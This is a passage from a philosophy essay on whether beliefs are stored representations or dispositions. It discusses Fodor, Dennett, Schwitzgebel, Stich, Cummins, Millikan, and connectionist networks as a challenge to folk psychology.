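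John Campbell objected that some ordinary knowledge, such as knowing the plot of *Bleak House*, doesn't seem to serve many projects either. Wright replied that such knowledge still affects behaviour differently depending on a person's other beliefs and desires. Someone who knows the plot can tell it truthfully, lie about it or keep quiet. By this test, B, about unplugged appliances, counts as a belief because we can use it to stop a saw as well as to start a kettle, whereas FIXIT's instruction R has only one use.

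Some philosophers think that speakers nonetheless have real knowledge of what words mean. In *Knowledge of Meaning*, Weiss (2004) defends *implicit* knowledge, a genuine attitude to a proposition that the knower may be unable to put into words. He contrasts it with tacit knowledge, which he takes to be a state that carries information but is not such an attitude. Waights Hickman, in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, likewise argues that speakers have rationally accessible knowledge of semantic facts and principles.

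This is plausible for the fact that "a" refers to John. Speakers can usually say whom a name refers to, and can use that fact to introduce John to a stranger or mislead someone looking for him. It is less plausible for technical rules of grammar. Thomas Nagel suggested that people know such a rule if, when someone states it clearly, they recognise it "from the inside" as one they have been following. Stich doubted that speakers could recognise the more abstract rules this way.

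Evans, Davies and Peacocke therefore give good reasons to think that content can describe a causal structure accurately, but not to think that the system knows that content in the ordinary sense. Wright reaches a similar position by considering how homing pigeons find their way. A theorist could write a program that takes in what a pigeon can sense and works out where the bird should fly. Scientists could then look for states in the pigeon that embody the program's information, without supposing that the pigeon knows the program.

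The queen rule is a single instruction, and deleting it would stop CHESS from bringing its queen out early in any game. If a program instead stored a separate queen move for each of 100 opening positions, a programmer would have to delete all 100 to get the same result. By a test like Davies's, only the program with the single instruction tacitly knows a general rule about its queen. Cummins says that inexplicit information doesn't function like "even tacit knowledge or belief", but this conflicts with Davies's account only if they mean the same thing by "tacit knowledge". Cummins and Davies can both accept that one instruction explains all the early queen moves, and that CHESS can neither reason from that instruction nor learn from its losses that the advice is bad.

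## Whether a belief must be a stored representation

Cummins denies that CHESS believes its queen rule, partly because the program has no representation of the rule to reason from. Many philosophers go further and identify a belief with a representation in the believer. On this view, which Cummins calls the *representational theory of intentionality*, to believe that p is to have a representation with the content p in the functional role of a belief. A representation with the same content in a different role might be a desire or fear that p instead. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), Eric Schwitzgebel, who rejects the theory, calls it probably the dominant model of belief in recent academic philosophy.

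Fodor defended the best-known version in the opening chapter of *Psychosemantics* (1987), which Bermúdez reprinted in the anthology *Philosophy of Psychology* (2006). In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, slightly simplified, his claim about belief is:

S believes that P if and only if there is a representation M such that S bears R to M, and M means that P

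R is a relation that only believers bear to representations. Fodor describes it as having a token of M "in your belief box", which is shorthand for the token's causal role. Hoping that P requires a token of the same type in the "hope box". He adds that thinking is a causal sequence of such tokens. When someone thinks "It's going to rain, so I'll go indoors", a token that means it is going to rain causes one that means she will go indoors.

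Fodor's main argument starts from the fact that trains of thought often resemble arguments. In "The Speckled Band", Sherlock Holmes notices a ventilator, a dummy bell-rope and a bed clamped to the floor, and suspects that the doctor has used a snake. These observations cause his suspicion and are also good reasons for it, so he expects them to convince Watson. Fodor asks what mechanism could make thoughts cause the conclusions they support. Computers do this by responding to the shapes of symbols in ways that fit their meanings. If minds work the same way, they must contain symbols. Fodor called this the only available theory of mental processes not known to be false, though researchers on neural networks were already working on an alternative.

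### Fodor's answer to the chess case

Fodor quotes Dennett's chess story and accepts that it refutes his claim as first stated. He sees that the program already operates on the principle about its queen without a token that expresses it, so it has more than the potential to form the belief.

One possible repair is to require the program to represent at least the more detailed rules that produce its early queen moves. Fodor rejects this because engineers could build those rules into the hardware. He also accepts, from Carroll's regress, that a machine can't run on written rules alone.

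Fodor therefore limits the theory to thoughts that occur as episodes in a mental process, and sums it up in the motto "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". If a thought helps cause another thought or an action, the system must have a token with that content. The rules that lead from one token to the next need not be explicit. The chess program would be a counterexample only if consulting the queen rule were a step in its operation, and Fodor assumes that it isn't. But the program does compute over positions on the board, and if it did so without representing them, the representational theory would be false of it.

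This answer makes the theory testable but narrower. Fodor treats "It thinks it should get its queen out early" as a derivative case, and some everyday attributions to people may be derivative too. Suppose we say that a man thinks everyone is out to cheat him. He may have a stored sentence to that effect, or only a habit of checking bills twice and reading contracts for traps. If most of the beliefs we use to describe people's characters are habits like this, Fodor's theory could be true of the core cases and still leave out much of what we mean by belief.

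### Dennett's replies

Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) explain in *Staving Off Catastrophe* that Fodor wanted to show that science could vindicate everyday psychology. He required it to find states that can be true or false, have causal powers, and largely obey the generalisations people already use about beliefs and desires. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, complained that by the end of the chapter Fodor was emphasising only content and causal powers. He asked what Fodor would say to someone who accepted that such states exist but thought they were not enough like beliefs. The brain may be full of states that, like a chess program's record of its squares, affect what a person does without matching anything we would ordinarily say the person believes.

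Dennett still thought Fodor's theory was worth pursuing. Geneticists made progress by treating each gene as a definite stretch of DNA, even though the details later turned out to be much messier. Dennett suggested that psychologists could likewise assume that beliefs are definite inner states, and give up the assumption if it stopped fitting their findings.

Fodor and Dennett disagreed more deeply about what gives a state its content. Fodor held that a state's function makes it a belief rather than a desire, but that its content depends mostly on causal links to the things it represents. Dennett pointed out that, on this view, a small child who uses the word "father" might already have the concept of a male parent, even if he fails every test of understanding "male" or "parent". Fodor even accepted that a creature's whole mental life might consist of the thought that three is a prime number.

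Dennett holds that content depends on function. In *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991), he considers a frog for which every consideration about how its detectors work and what they are good for favours attributing one belief, and he denies that the frog could believe something else. On this view, finding a token in a system would not by itself show what the system believed, because we would also have to know how the system uses the token.

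### Beliefs that nobody has stored

Dennett raises another objection in his review of Fodor's earlier book. His readers already knew that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, but he guessed that they had never had the thought. Schwitzgebel gives the similar example of someone who believes that there are eight planets, and who seems also to believe that there are fewer than nine, and perhaps fewer than 127. The list of such beliefs is endless, so no brain could store them all.

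The usual answer is that people store a core set of beliefs and can derive the rest. For example, a person who has stored the belief that wild animals don't wear clothes can infer that zebras don't wear overcoats. Fodor says that a belief like the one about zebras is only a disposition to produce a token. He suggests identifying such beliefs with whatever follows from a person's occurrent beliefs (the ones tokened at the time) by inference rules the person explicitly accepts.

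Counting everything that follows from a person's stored representations as a belief includes too much. Someone who has the axioms of arithmetic in mind and accepts the rules of logic would believe every theorem that follows from them, including theorems that nobody has proved. Counting only what she can infer quickly and easily would leave no sharp line between what she believes and what she could work out. Fodor doesn't mind some vagueness here, because he thinks only occurrent attitudes can be causes.

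But we also use unstored beliefs to explain actions. A woman sits down on an unfamiliar chair, and we say that she believed it would hold her, although she never thought about it. Fodor could say that she had the thought unconsciously, or that she simply relied on the chair, much as the fault-finding program relies on the power supply when it tests a capacitor. In the second case, our explanation is still useful, but it does not cite a cause of the kind he requires.

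Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, are stricter than Fodor and say that people literally believe only what they have stored. They think that whether someone has stored "there are fewer than 127 planets" is an empirical question. Inference takes time, so other things being equal, a person should be slower to judge this sentence than "there are eight planets" if only the second is stored. They admit that there are exceptions, since a person might take longer to recall an old password than to work out whether the universe contains more atoms than there have been presidents called Bush. They also admit that their view makes a "hash" of our intuitions about who believes what. It implies that before reading Dennett, most of his readers did not believe that zebras go without overcoats.

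### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

In a blog post, *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Schwitzgebel says he thinks that to believe there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to act and react as someone with that belief characteristically does. Such a person will go to the fridge if she wants a beer, and will be surprised if she finds none there. On this view, called *dispositionalism*, belief does not depend on what is stored. Dispositionalism easily accounts for the belief of Dennett's readers that zebras do not wear overcoats, because they were already disposed to deny that zebras do and would have been astonished to see one in a coat. Unlike an attribution from behaviour alone, it also takes account of feelings and of the conclusions a person tends to draw.

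Describing a person's dispositions also helps with cases where neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't" seems right. Schwitzgebel imagines a mother who says her son does not smoke marijuana and criticises a friend whose child does. Yet she feels suspicious when her son comes home late with red eyes, and may tell her therapist she is worried. Schwitzgebel holds that once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further question about what she really believes.

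Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the mother has stored both beliefs, in separate parts of memory that guide different behaviour. They cite the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. If he kept these beliefs in different "fragments" of memory, he could hold all three without noticing the contradiction. This could also explain the mother's behaviour. But a single suspicion that she tries not to think about would explain it equally well, so we can't conclude from it that she has stored two contradictory beliefs.

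Schwitzgebel also objects that we know too little about the mind's architecture to build a particular design into the definition of belief. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, written for the collection *The Nature of Belief*, he asks which representations cause a given action. When someone goes to the fridge for a beer, the cause might be a representation that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer in the kitchen, or that the bottles from Tuesday are still cold. A dispositionalist doesn't need to choose among these. In an earlier post, *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel says he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists found the structure that a person has whenever she believes that her daughter is at school.

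### Experiments on sorting, inference and lying

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that psychology already gives us good reason to accept stored representations. One of their examples comes from work on concepts that Jerome Bruner and colleagues published in 1956. People asked to pick out the spades and clubs from a pack of cards are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked for the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though the correct cards are the same. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the form in which each group represents the task, since the second description contains negations and takes longer to match to a card.

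A dispositionalist can say that one group is disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly, but this only restates the result. The experiment is good evidence that the form of a representation matters, but weaker evidence about stored beliefs, because the participants have only just received their instructions and the slower group may be following a longer procedure.

An experiment on inference by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2012) raises the same question. Participants read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". The experimenters then flashed a 3 too briefly for participants to notice, which made them respond faster to an 8. Flashing an 8 did not help them respond to a 3. A simple association between the two numbers might be expected to work in both directions, so Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that people unconsciously draw inferences from the structure of the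 sentence.

This result supports tokens for 3 and 8, but not necessarily one for the whole conditional. Reading the sentence might have set up a temporary instruction to get ready for an 8 after a 3, which participants then executed without consulting it. To test this, researchers could show participants that there is no 8 and see whether they become quicker to judge that there is no 3. A stored conditional could also serve as a premise for this inference, but a one-way instruction would not make the judgment quicker.

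The experiment they discuss at greatest length is about lying. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter-turn at a time. They then offered some students 1 dollar and others 20 dollars to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. A control group told no lie. Each of the three groups had 20 students. Afterwards, an interviewer asked all the students to rate the tasks, and their willingness to do a similar experiment, on scales from −5 to +5.

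| Group | Average enjoyment | Average willingness to take part again |
|---|---|---|
| Told no lie | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| Lied for 20 dollars | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Lied for 1 dollar | +1.35 | +1.20 |

If rewards made people like a task, the students who received 20 dollars should have liked the tasks most. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the result by a conflict between beliefs. The students who received 1 dollar believed that they were good people, but also that they had lied for no good reason. This conflict was unpleasant, and they could escape it by coming to believe that the tasks had been fun, which would mean that they had not lied. The students who received 20 dollars had a good enough reason to lie, so they did not need to change their minds.

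On a dispositionalist reading, the students who lied for 1 dollar acquired some of the dispositions of people who had enjoyed the tasks. They rated the tasks more highly and were more willing to take part again. How far they believed that the tasks were fun depends on their other dispositions, such as whether they would have been bored if they had turned pegs again. This reading describes the change but does not explain it. The psychologist Daryl Bem suggested that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do, so someone who praises a task for only a dollar may infer that he liked it. This explanation does not require a conflict with an earlier belief.

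The evidence for this kind of attitude change is also less secure than Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported a replication in 39 laboratories with almost 5,000 participants, using a related design in which people wrote essays against their own views. People who felt free to refuse were expected to change their attitudes more, because they had no excuse for what they wrote, but the study found no reliable difference between them and people with less choice.

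Other results show that beliefs affect behaviour, but don't show what form those beliefs take. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports research that varied whether smokers believed a cigarette contained nicotine independently of whether it did. Believing they were getting nicotine reduced their cravings more than actually getting it. A representationalist would expect this, but so would a dispositionalist who thinks that believing something includes a tendency to feel certain ways.

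### Attributions as measurements

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also argue from language. People can apparently believe anything they can say, and say anything they can believe. This would be easy to explain if beliefs were relations to inner sentences.

The philosopher Robert Matthews, whose 1984 paper Fodor cites beside the chess story, gives a different account in *The Measure of Mind* (2007). He compares attributing a belief with measuring a physical quantity. "The parcel has a mass of 5 kilograms" relates a parcel to the number 5, but the parcel doesn't contain that number. The number identifies the parcel's mass by its place on a scale. Similarly, "She believes that the shop is shut" uses a proposition to identify one of her psychological states. She really is in that state, but nothing in her has to have the structure of the sentence.

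A scale of mass works because relations between numbers match relations between objects. If m(a) is the number assigned to object a, then

m(a) > m(b) if and only if a outweighs b on a balance

m(a and b together) = m(a) + m(b)

Not every feature of the numbers we use to measure objects corresponds to something in the objects. A parcel with a mass of 5 kilograms has a mass of about 11 pounds, so the number depends on the unit, and the fact that 5 is prime isn't a fact about the parcel. Matthews's view implies the same caution about sentences. "The shop is shut" has a subject and a predicate, but we can't infer that the belief has two corresponding parts. The match between what people can say and what they can believe is also less surprising if we use sentences as our scale for beliefs.

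The comparison undermines the inference from the form of an attribution to the form of a mental state, but it doesn't show that there are no inner sentences. Physicists discovered that temperature depends on the motion of molecules, and psychologists might discover that the states we measure with sentences contain sentence-like representations. The comparison also needs something that corresponds to the balance. Logical relations between propositions are an obvious candidate, since someone who believes that the shop is shut and that Ann is at the shop will usually infer that Ann is at a shut shop. But people often fail to draw conclusions much simpler than those a perfect scale would require.

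### From explaining behaviour to defining belief

The experiments and Fodor's Holmes argument concern what best explains behaviour and reasoning. The examples of the zebras, the suspicious mother and the chess program concern when someone or something counts as a believer. Matthews's argument concerns what we commit ourselves to when we attribute a belief. Because these are different questions, a dispositionalist could accept that every representation in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanations exists and still deny that beliefs are representations.

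Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that would be a mistake. They say that, at least for things natural science studies, we should accept the account our best explanations require. A disposition does not cause anything by itself, just as a glass's fragility will not break it unless something hits it. If representations cause the effects we attribute to beliefs, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum see no reason to say beliefs are something else.

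They support this with the *sleeper effect*, in which people reject a claim because of its source but find it more convincing later, when they no longer connect it with that source. They ask how a disposition could grow stronger when nobody exercises it. A rubber band's disposition to snap does so when the band is left unused in a drawer. But a chemist can explain this by how the material has changed, which supports their view that the explanation lies in what underlies the disposition.

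We need to know whether belief is more like fragility or being a cat. Glass and dry biscuits are both fragile, although they are made of different things. But many people would say that animals found on another planet weren't really cats if they looked and behaved like cats but had different DNA and a separate evolutionary history. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use the cat example to explain what they mean by a "deep" kind. Their experiments support the claim that human belief has an underlying structure, but can't show that anything without that structure has no beliefs.

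We might keep the word "belief" even if Fodor's theory failed. Jones and colleagues point out that people still call each other phlegmatic, although nobody now thinks phlegm is responsible. But they agree with Fodor that beliefs would hardly be worth arguing about if they no longer explained behaviour. Schwitzgebel is willing to identify believing with an underlying state if the laws of nature guarantee that the state and the dispositions associated with believing always occur together.

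Neither side would count a stored sentence as a belief if it never affected what a person thinks, feels or does, because representationalists also require the sentence to have the right functional role. The two sides disagree about a person who has every disposition of someone who believes that the shop is shut, but has no representation with that content. Schwitzgebel would say that she believes it, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would deny this. None of their experiments tests such a case, because their explanations assume that the participants have the relevant representations.

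## Representations that are not beliefs

Cummins holds that a pocket calculator represents numbers, as the adding machine does, but has no beliefs. When it adds 2 and 3, it produces a token that stands for five. Five is a number, not a proposition, so the token by itself is neither true nor false. We could say that the calculator takes the sum to be five, which is true, but it can't infer anything about the world from this and no evidence would change its answer, so it doesn't meet Cummins's conditions for belief.

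Cummins concludes that representation in computational theories differs from the intentionality of thought. In *Conceptual role semantics and the explanatory role of content* (1992), he separates the problem of representation from the problem of what makes beliefs and other attitudes true or false. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), he adds an argument for this separation. Cognitive scientists use representation to explain thinking, so if philosophers define representation by what a rational thinker would believe, they explain belief by rationality, rationality by representation, and representation by belief. He allows that a system must represent something to think that p, but it may not have to represent p.

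### States that feed into belief

Many of the representations in people's heads are not beliefs. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) calls a psychological state *subdoxastic* if it helps to cause a belief but is not itself a belief. One of his examples comes from Bela Julesz's experiments on depth perception. Julesz showed people two copies of a random 100-by-100 grid of black and white dots, one to each eye. When the copies were identical, the pattern looked flat. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section appeared in front of the rest if he had moved it towards the nose, and behind it if he had moved it towards the ear.

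The viewers believed that some dots looked nearer than others, but they couldn't say why. Their visual systems must have measured the shift. Stich supposes that at some stage a state represented a dot as displaced by, say, five seconds of arc towards the nose. This state helped produce the belief about depth, but we would not say the viewers believed anything about seconds of arc.

Stich thinks we refuse to call such a state a belief because it lacks two features that beliefs normally have, access and *inferential integration*. People can report what they believe and become conscious of it when asked, but the viewers could report only the depth. Inferential integration means that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. The state that represents the displacement can lead only to a few beliefs about how things look. It is also isolated from what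 the viewer learns. If a scientist told her that the dot was displaced, she might believe it, but being told would not produce the state in her visual system.

Stich makes the same point about the states that may store the rules of a speaker's grammar. Suppose a woman's language system stores a rule r, and she comes to believe that if r is correct, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also believed r, she would probably conclude that Chomsky was mistaken. The stored rule doesn't lead her to this conclusion, even though it helps her understand what people say.

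Access and integration are harder to separate in an experiment by Eckhard Hess. He showed men two copies of a photograph of a young woman, with her pupils enlarged in one. The men found her more attractive in that copy but couldn't say what the difference was. Some might have noticed it if Hess had asked about her pupils, so the information was not completely inaccessible to them. Stich therefore relies on its inferential isolation from their beliefs. A man who believed that her earlobes were larger in the retouched copy would not conclude that several of her features were larger unless he first noticed the pupils.

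The philosopher Gilbert Harman had proposed a view that would remove the boundary. He argued that perceivers infer how far away things are, that this inference starts from the stimulation of the retina, and that only beliefs can serve as premises in an inference. On this view, stimulations of the retina are beliefs. Stich accepts that perception may involve inference from the retina onwards, but he denies that only beliefs can take part in inference. Harman admitted that most people know nothing about their retinas, and suggested that the content of these retinal beliefs might be impossible to put into words. Stich finds it easy to state the content, which is that the retina is being stimulated in a certain way, but he denies that the perceiver believes it.

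Stich and Cummins agree that such states represent things, but they explain this in opposite directions. For Stich, a state represents that p if it resembles the belief that p in its causes, its effects or the inferences it enters into. How close the resemblance must be depends on the theorist's purposes. Cummins rejects this sort of definition as circular because it uses belief to explain representation.

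Philosophers also disagree about which of Stich's two features matters when a state has only one of them. Declan Smithies (2019), in a blog post also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argues that access to consciousness determines whether such a state is a belief. He varies the Chomsky example. If the woman would consciously judge r to be correct but never draws the conclusion about Chomsky, she seems irrational, and Smithies takes this to show that she believes r. If she draws the conclusion but would not judge r to be correct, she also seems irrational, and he takes this to show that she doesn't believe r.

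The second case is less convincing. Someone who constantly reasons from r but never consciously accepts it resembles a person with a repressed belief, and Stich allows for repressed beliefs by supposing that some mechanism blocks access to them. Smithies's view also implies that a system without consciousness has no beliefs, however well it reasons from its representations. Cummins's conditions do not include consciousness and are closer to Stich's integration.

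### Whether isolated states need content

If a state can affect only a few others, we may be able to explain what it does without mentioning its content. Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, argues that explanations need content for *isotropic* processes, whose results almost any evidence could in principle revise. He imagines an analyst working out the colour of an object in a satellite image, who has to estimate the lighting. The analyst may change this estimate after reading an article about daylight at Stanford, or on learning that the object stands on red soil under constant cloud. No description of the stimulation reaching the analyst's eyes and ears will cover everything that could have this effect. The different routes all lead to a state about the lighting, so we need content to describe the pattern.

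Knoll contrasts this with lightness constancy, our ability to see a sheet of paper as evenly white even when part of it is in shadow. Sharp changes in brightness usually come from a change in the surface, and gradual ones from a change in the lighting. If six neighbouring points on the retina register brightnesses of 80, 80, 80, 20, 20 and 20, the sudden drop of 60 puts the visual system into a state we can label "change of surface". Readings of 80, 68, 56, 44, 32 and 20 fall by only 12 at a time and put it into the state "change of lighting".

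The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 2010 that we need content to explain this process, because it tends to produce accurate perceptions. Knoll replies that the pattern of brightness determines which state occurs, and that the states are useful because they usually correlate with changes in surface or lighting. We can say this without calling any state correct or incorrect.

We can test Knoll's reply by projecting sharp stripes of shadow onto a white horse. The brightness drops suddenly at the edge of each stripe, so the visual system goes into its "change of surface" state, and the horse may look like a zebra. Knoll can predict this as well as Burge can. To call it a mistake, we have to say what the state is supposed to indicate, but Knoll needs to say only that the usual correlation does not hold here. Shea could answer that a state gets its content from a correlation that the system exploits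 to do its job, so Knoll's explanation already depends on what gives the state content.

Perceptual systems can also learn. People usually interpret what they see as if light came from above, but Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) found that this assumption can shift when touch repeatedly conflicts with sight. Michael Rescorla objects that without content we can't explain why experience changes the assumption in one way rather than another. Knoll answers by imagining a mechanism with a tube of water for each possible colour of lighting. The more water a tube has held, the stiffer the spring on its outlet becomes, so the tube keeps more water next time and has more influence on the result. The mechanism adapts to its surroundings although nothing in it represents how common each colour is. Knoll admits that this is a just-so story and doesn't explain the actual findings, but the example does show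 that a process can learn from one kind of experience without being open to evidence of every kind.

Knoll's criterion doesn't separate beliefs from other representations, and he doesn't claim that it does. He argues that the system for processing speech sounds is open to wide revision, though few people would call its states beliefs. The criterion also gives an odd result for calculators. The keys someone presses determine what a calculator displays, so its numerical content seems to play no part in the explanation, although we need that content to describe the calculator as adding.

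Knoll discusses a similar example from Ramsey, in which Bob follows rules for manipulating symbols he doesn't understand and ends up with the symbol for Alice's brother-in-law. Ramsey says we can't explain Bob's success unless we treat the symbols as representing people. Knoll thinks we can explain it just by pointing out that relations between the symbols match relations in the family. But according to Cummins, we discover what symbols represent by finding such a match. Knoll's criterion is therefore more useful for deciding when we need content to explain why one state follows another than for deciding whether a system represents anything.

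### Applying a representation to a target

Even when a belief rests on a representation, the two can have different contents. The chess machine in Cummins's 1996 book records a position in a table that gives the piece at each row and column. The table doesn't specify whether this is the current position or one that the machine expects to reach. That depends on what the machine is using the table for. A representation's *target*, in Cummins's terms, is whatever the system is using it to represent on a particular occasion.

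The machine might keep one table in a storage location called CURRENT_POSITION. Its other routines treat whatever is there as the position on the board. Cummins calls the mechanism that puts tables there an *intender*. The intender's function makes the current position the target, and the state of the game determines which position that is.

Suppose that the current position is P1. While looking ahead, the machine builds an exact table of P2, the position that would follow a certain move, and a programming error makes it store this table in CURRENT_POSITION. Cummins calls such a use of a representation an *application*. The content of an application is that the target is as the representation shows it, so it depends on both:

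content of application = f(content of representation, target)

| What the table represents | Target | Content of the application | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | The position after the move | The position after the move is P2 | True |
| P2 | The current position, which is P1 | The current position is P2 | False |

For Cummins, an attitude is an application with a certain role in the system, and an application is a belief if the system can reason from it but doesn't treat it as a goal. The machine therefore believes that the current position is P2, which is false, although its table represents P2 perfectly. A programmer who checked the table only for misplaced pieces would never find the fault. (His 1986 conditions would also require the machine to be able to test its table against evidence.)

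This is a problem for Fodor's formula, under which believing that P requires a representation that means P. The table represents an arrangement of pieces, which cannot be true or false. The machine may even be unable to build a representation that means "the current position is P2". Yet it believes that the current position is P2, and this attribution, unlike the remark about the queen, depends on a particular token.

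Cummins thinks a machine could believe that Socrates was a Greek philosopher if it put symbols for "Greek" and "philosopher" in a location reserved for properties of Socrates. He doubts that people have anything so specialised, but we can't work out from the content of a belief which representations it requires.

Targets also separate truth from correctness. Cummins imagines a student who remembers that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone. This is true, but it is the wrong answer to an exam question that asks for the best description of the effect, because people also recognise letters more easily in pronounceable nonsense words. A false representation can likewise be the right one to use. One of Cummins's examples of stored information is the sentence "In chess, one should develop the queen early." It is false, but a program for teaching chess might need it for a list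 of beginners' mistakes.

### Millikan's objections

Cummins wants the content of a representation to be independent of how a system uses it, because otherwise the system could not use it wrongly. He therefore holds that a representation represents everything that shares its structure. Ruth Garrett Millikan, in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* (2000), objects that structure alone does not determine content, because we also need a rule for matching the parts of the representation with parts of the world. Suppose the chess machine's table has a king at (1, 7). The king is in the top row if the first number gives the row, but near the bottom left of the board if it gives the column. With a sufficiently contrived rule, we could match the table with any position.

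Millikan argues that the rule comes from the *consumer*, the part of the system that uses the representation. If natural selection or learning has equipped the consumer to read the first number as the row, then that number means the row. She finds it peculiar that on Cummins's account an application could be correct even if the system broke down when it tried to use the representation, for instance because the representation was upside down for its user.

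Cummins responded in the same issue with *Reply to Millikan* (2000). Millikan can agree with him that a system must be able to use a representation wrongly, because her rule depends on how the consumer is supposed to read representations in general, not on how it uses a particular one. The example of P1 and P2 also still holds despite her criticism, because the machine can read every table by the same rule and still store one in the wrong place.

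Another of Millikan's suggestions is more helpful to Fodor. We could treat the location of a representation as part of what does the representing. The table and its place in CURRENT_POSITION would then together mean that the current position is P2, so the belief would have a matching representation. This is a reasonable way to describe the machine, since its routines use the location to find the current position. Cummins could reply that the location is not a data structure that the machine builds, but he and Fodor would then disagree mainly about how much of the machine to count as one representation.

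Millikan also rejects the idea that an application first gets its content and then becomes a belief or a desire. In her theory, different principles fix the content of representations that state facts and of those that direct action. To say what a table's content was, we would first have to know whether the machine was using it to record a position or to aim for one.

### Meaning and content

Cummins and Millikan disagree about language too. Millikan counts sentences as representations because differences between sentences correspond to differences in what they describe. Swapping the names in "John loves Jane", for example, reverses who is said to love whom. Cummins holds that sentences convey messages by convention, without sharing the structure of what they are about.

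Cummins and Martin Roth later drew a more general distinction between *meaning* and *content*. Meaning covers what words and sentences mean and what people mean by them, and cognitive science has to explain it. Content belongs to mental representations and to signals that indicate things, and cognitive scientists use it in their explanations. They think it is a mistake to treat the two as the same.

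*Truth and Meaning* (Cummins 2002) gives the example of someone who goes to milk a cow. She may have a mental symbol that refers to cows, but she has to know what cows look like before she can apply it to one, and she can't learn from the symbol where to find the udder. Her knowledge of cows guides what she does, while the symbol only signals that she has recognised a cow or calls up more of what she knows. Cummins concludes that understanding the word "cow" requires this knowledge and not just a symbol that refers to cows. A defender of Fodor's inner code can say that the knowledge consists of further mental sentences, but the symbol would then matter only as a part of those sentences or as a pointer to them.

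Knowledge also doesn't combine the way symbols do. We can combine the symbols for "striped" and "fish" into a symbol for striped fish, but combining what we know about stripes with what we know about fish doesn't automatically give us a theory of striped fish.

The number 9 in a chess program's table may stand for a queen. A player who understands the word "queen" knows how the piece moves, what it is worth and why it is risky to bring it out early, but the number contains none of this information. The program's routines can supply the moves and the value, though the program in Dennett's story evidently had nothing that accounted for the risk.

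## Networks in which no part carries a single belief

A neural network can store many facts in one set of numbers, none of which stands for any single fact. A chess program's table, by contrast, has a separate entry for each square, so a programmer can point to the number that stands for the queen. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that if human memory works like such a network, there are no such things as beliefs.

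### How a small network works

A connectionist network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has a numerical *activation*, and each connection has a strength, or *weight*. As the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky defines it, the influence of one unit on another is the first unit's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. The second unit adds up all the influences on it, usually with a constant of its own called a *bias*, and turns the total z into its own activation a. A common formula for this is

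a = 1/(1 + e^−z)

A total of 0 gives an activation of 0.5, a total of 3 gives about 0.95, and a total of −3 gives about 0.05.

In a *feedforward* network, activation passes in one direction, from the input units through a layer of *hidden* units to the output units. The weights usually start at random values. During training, a programmer presents inputs with the right answers, and a procedure called *backpropagation* calculates how much each weight contributed to the error in the output. It then changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions the answers are nearly right, although nobody has chosen the weights or decided what the hidden units should respond to.

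### Sixteen propositions, then seventeen

Ramsey and colleagues trained a network of this kind, Network A, to judge whether sixteen propositions were true. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". Network A had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. If every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, it had 68 weights and 5 biases.

Each proposition was a string of sixteen ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the property. "Dogs" was 11000011 and "fur" was 00001111. Training stopped when the output was consistently above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set.

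The network needs hidden units because of how its inputs are coded. "Scales" is 00110000 and "legs" is 00111100, so "legs" is "scales" with two more ones. Adding those two ones has to change the answer from yes to no for fish, which have scales but no legs, and from no to yes for dogs. If the input units connected directly to the output unit, the two ones would change the output unit's total input by the same amount whatever the animal, so no set of weights could give the right answers for both.

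Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network, Network B, in the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, but according to Ramsey and colleagues, none of these differences could be singled out as the place where Network B stored the extra proposition.

### Why such networks threaten belief

Ramsey and colleagues claim that common sense treats beliefs as *functionally discrete* states that have content and help cause behaviour and other beliefs. They call this claim *propositional modularity*. One sign that we treat beliefs as discrete is that we think people can gain or lose them one at a time. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

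We also think that one belief can be active while another is not. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would let him infer that the butler is lying. We ordinarily assume that there is a fact about whether he used one of them or both.

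In a *semantic network*, an older kind of memory model, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete the node for one proposition without changing the rest, and can check whether a particular search reached it. In Network A, each answer depends on many weights, each of which helps to produce many answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular proposition helped cause an answer.

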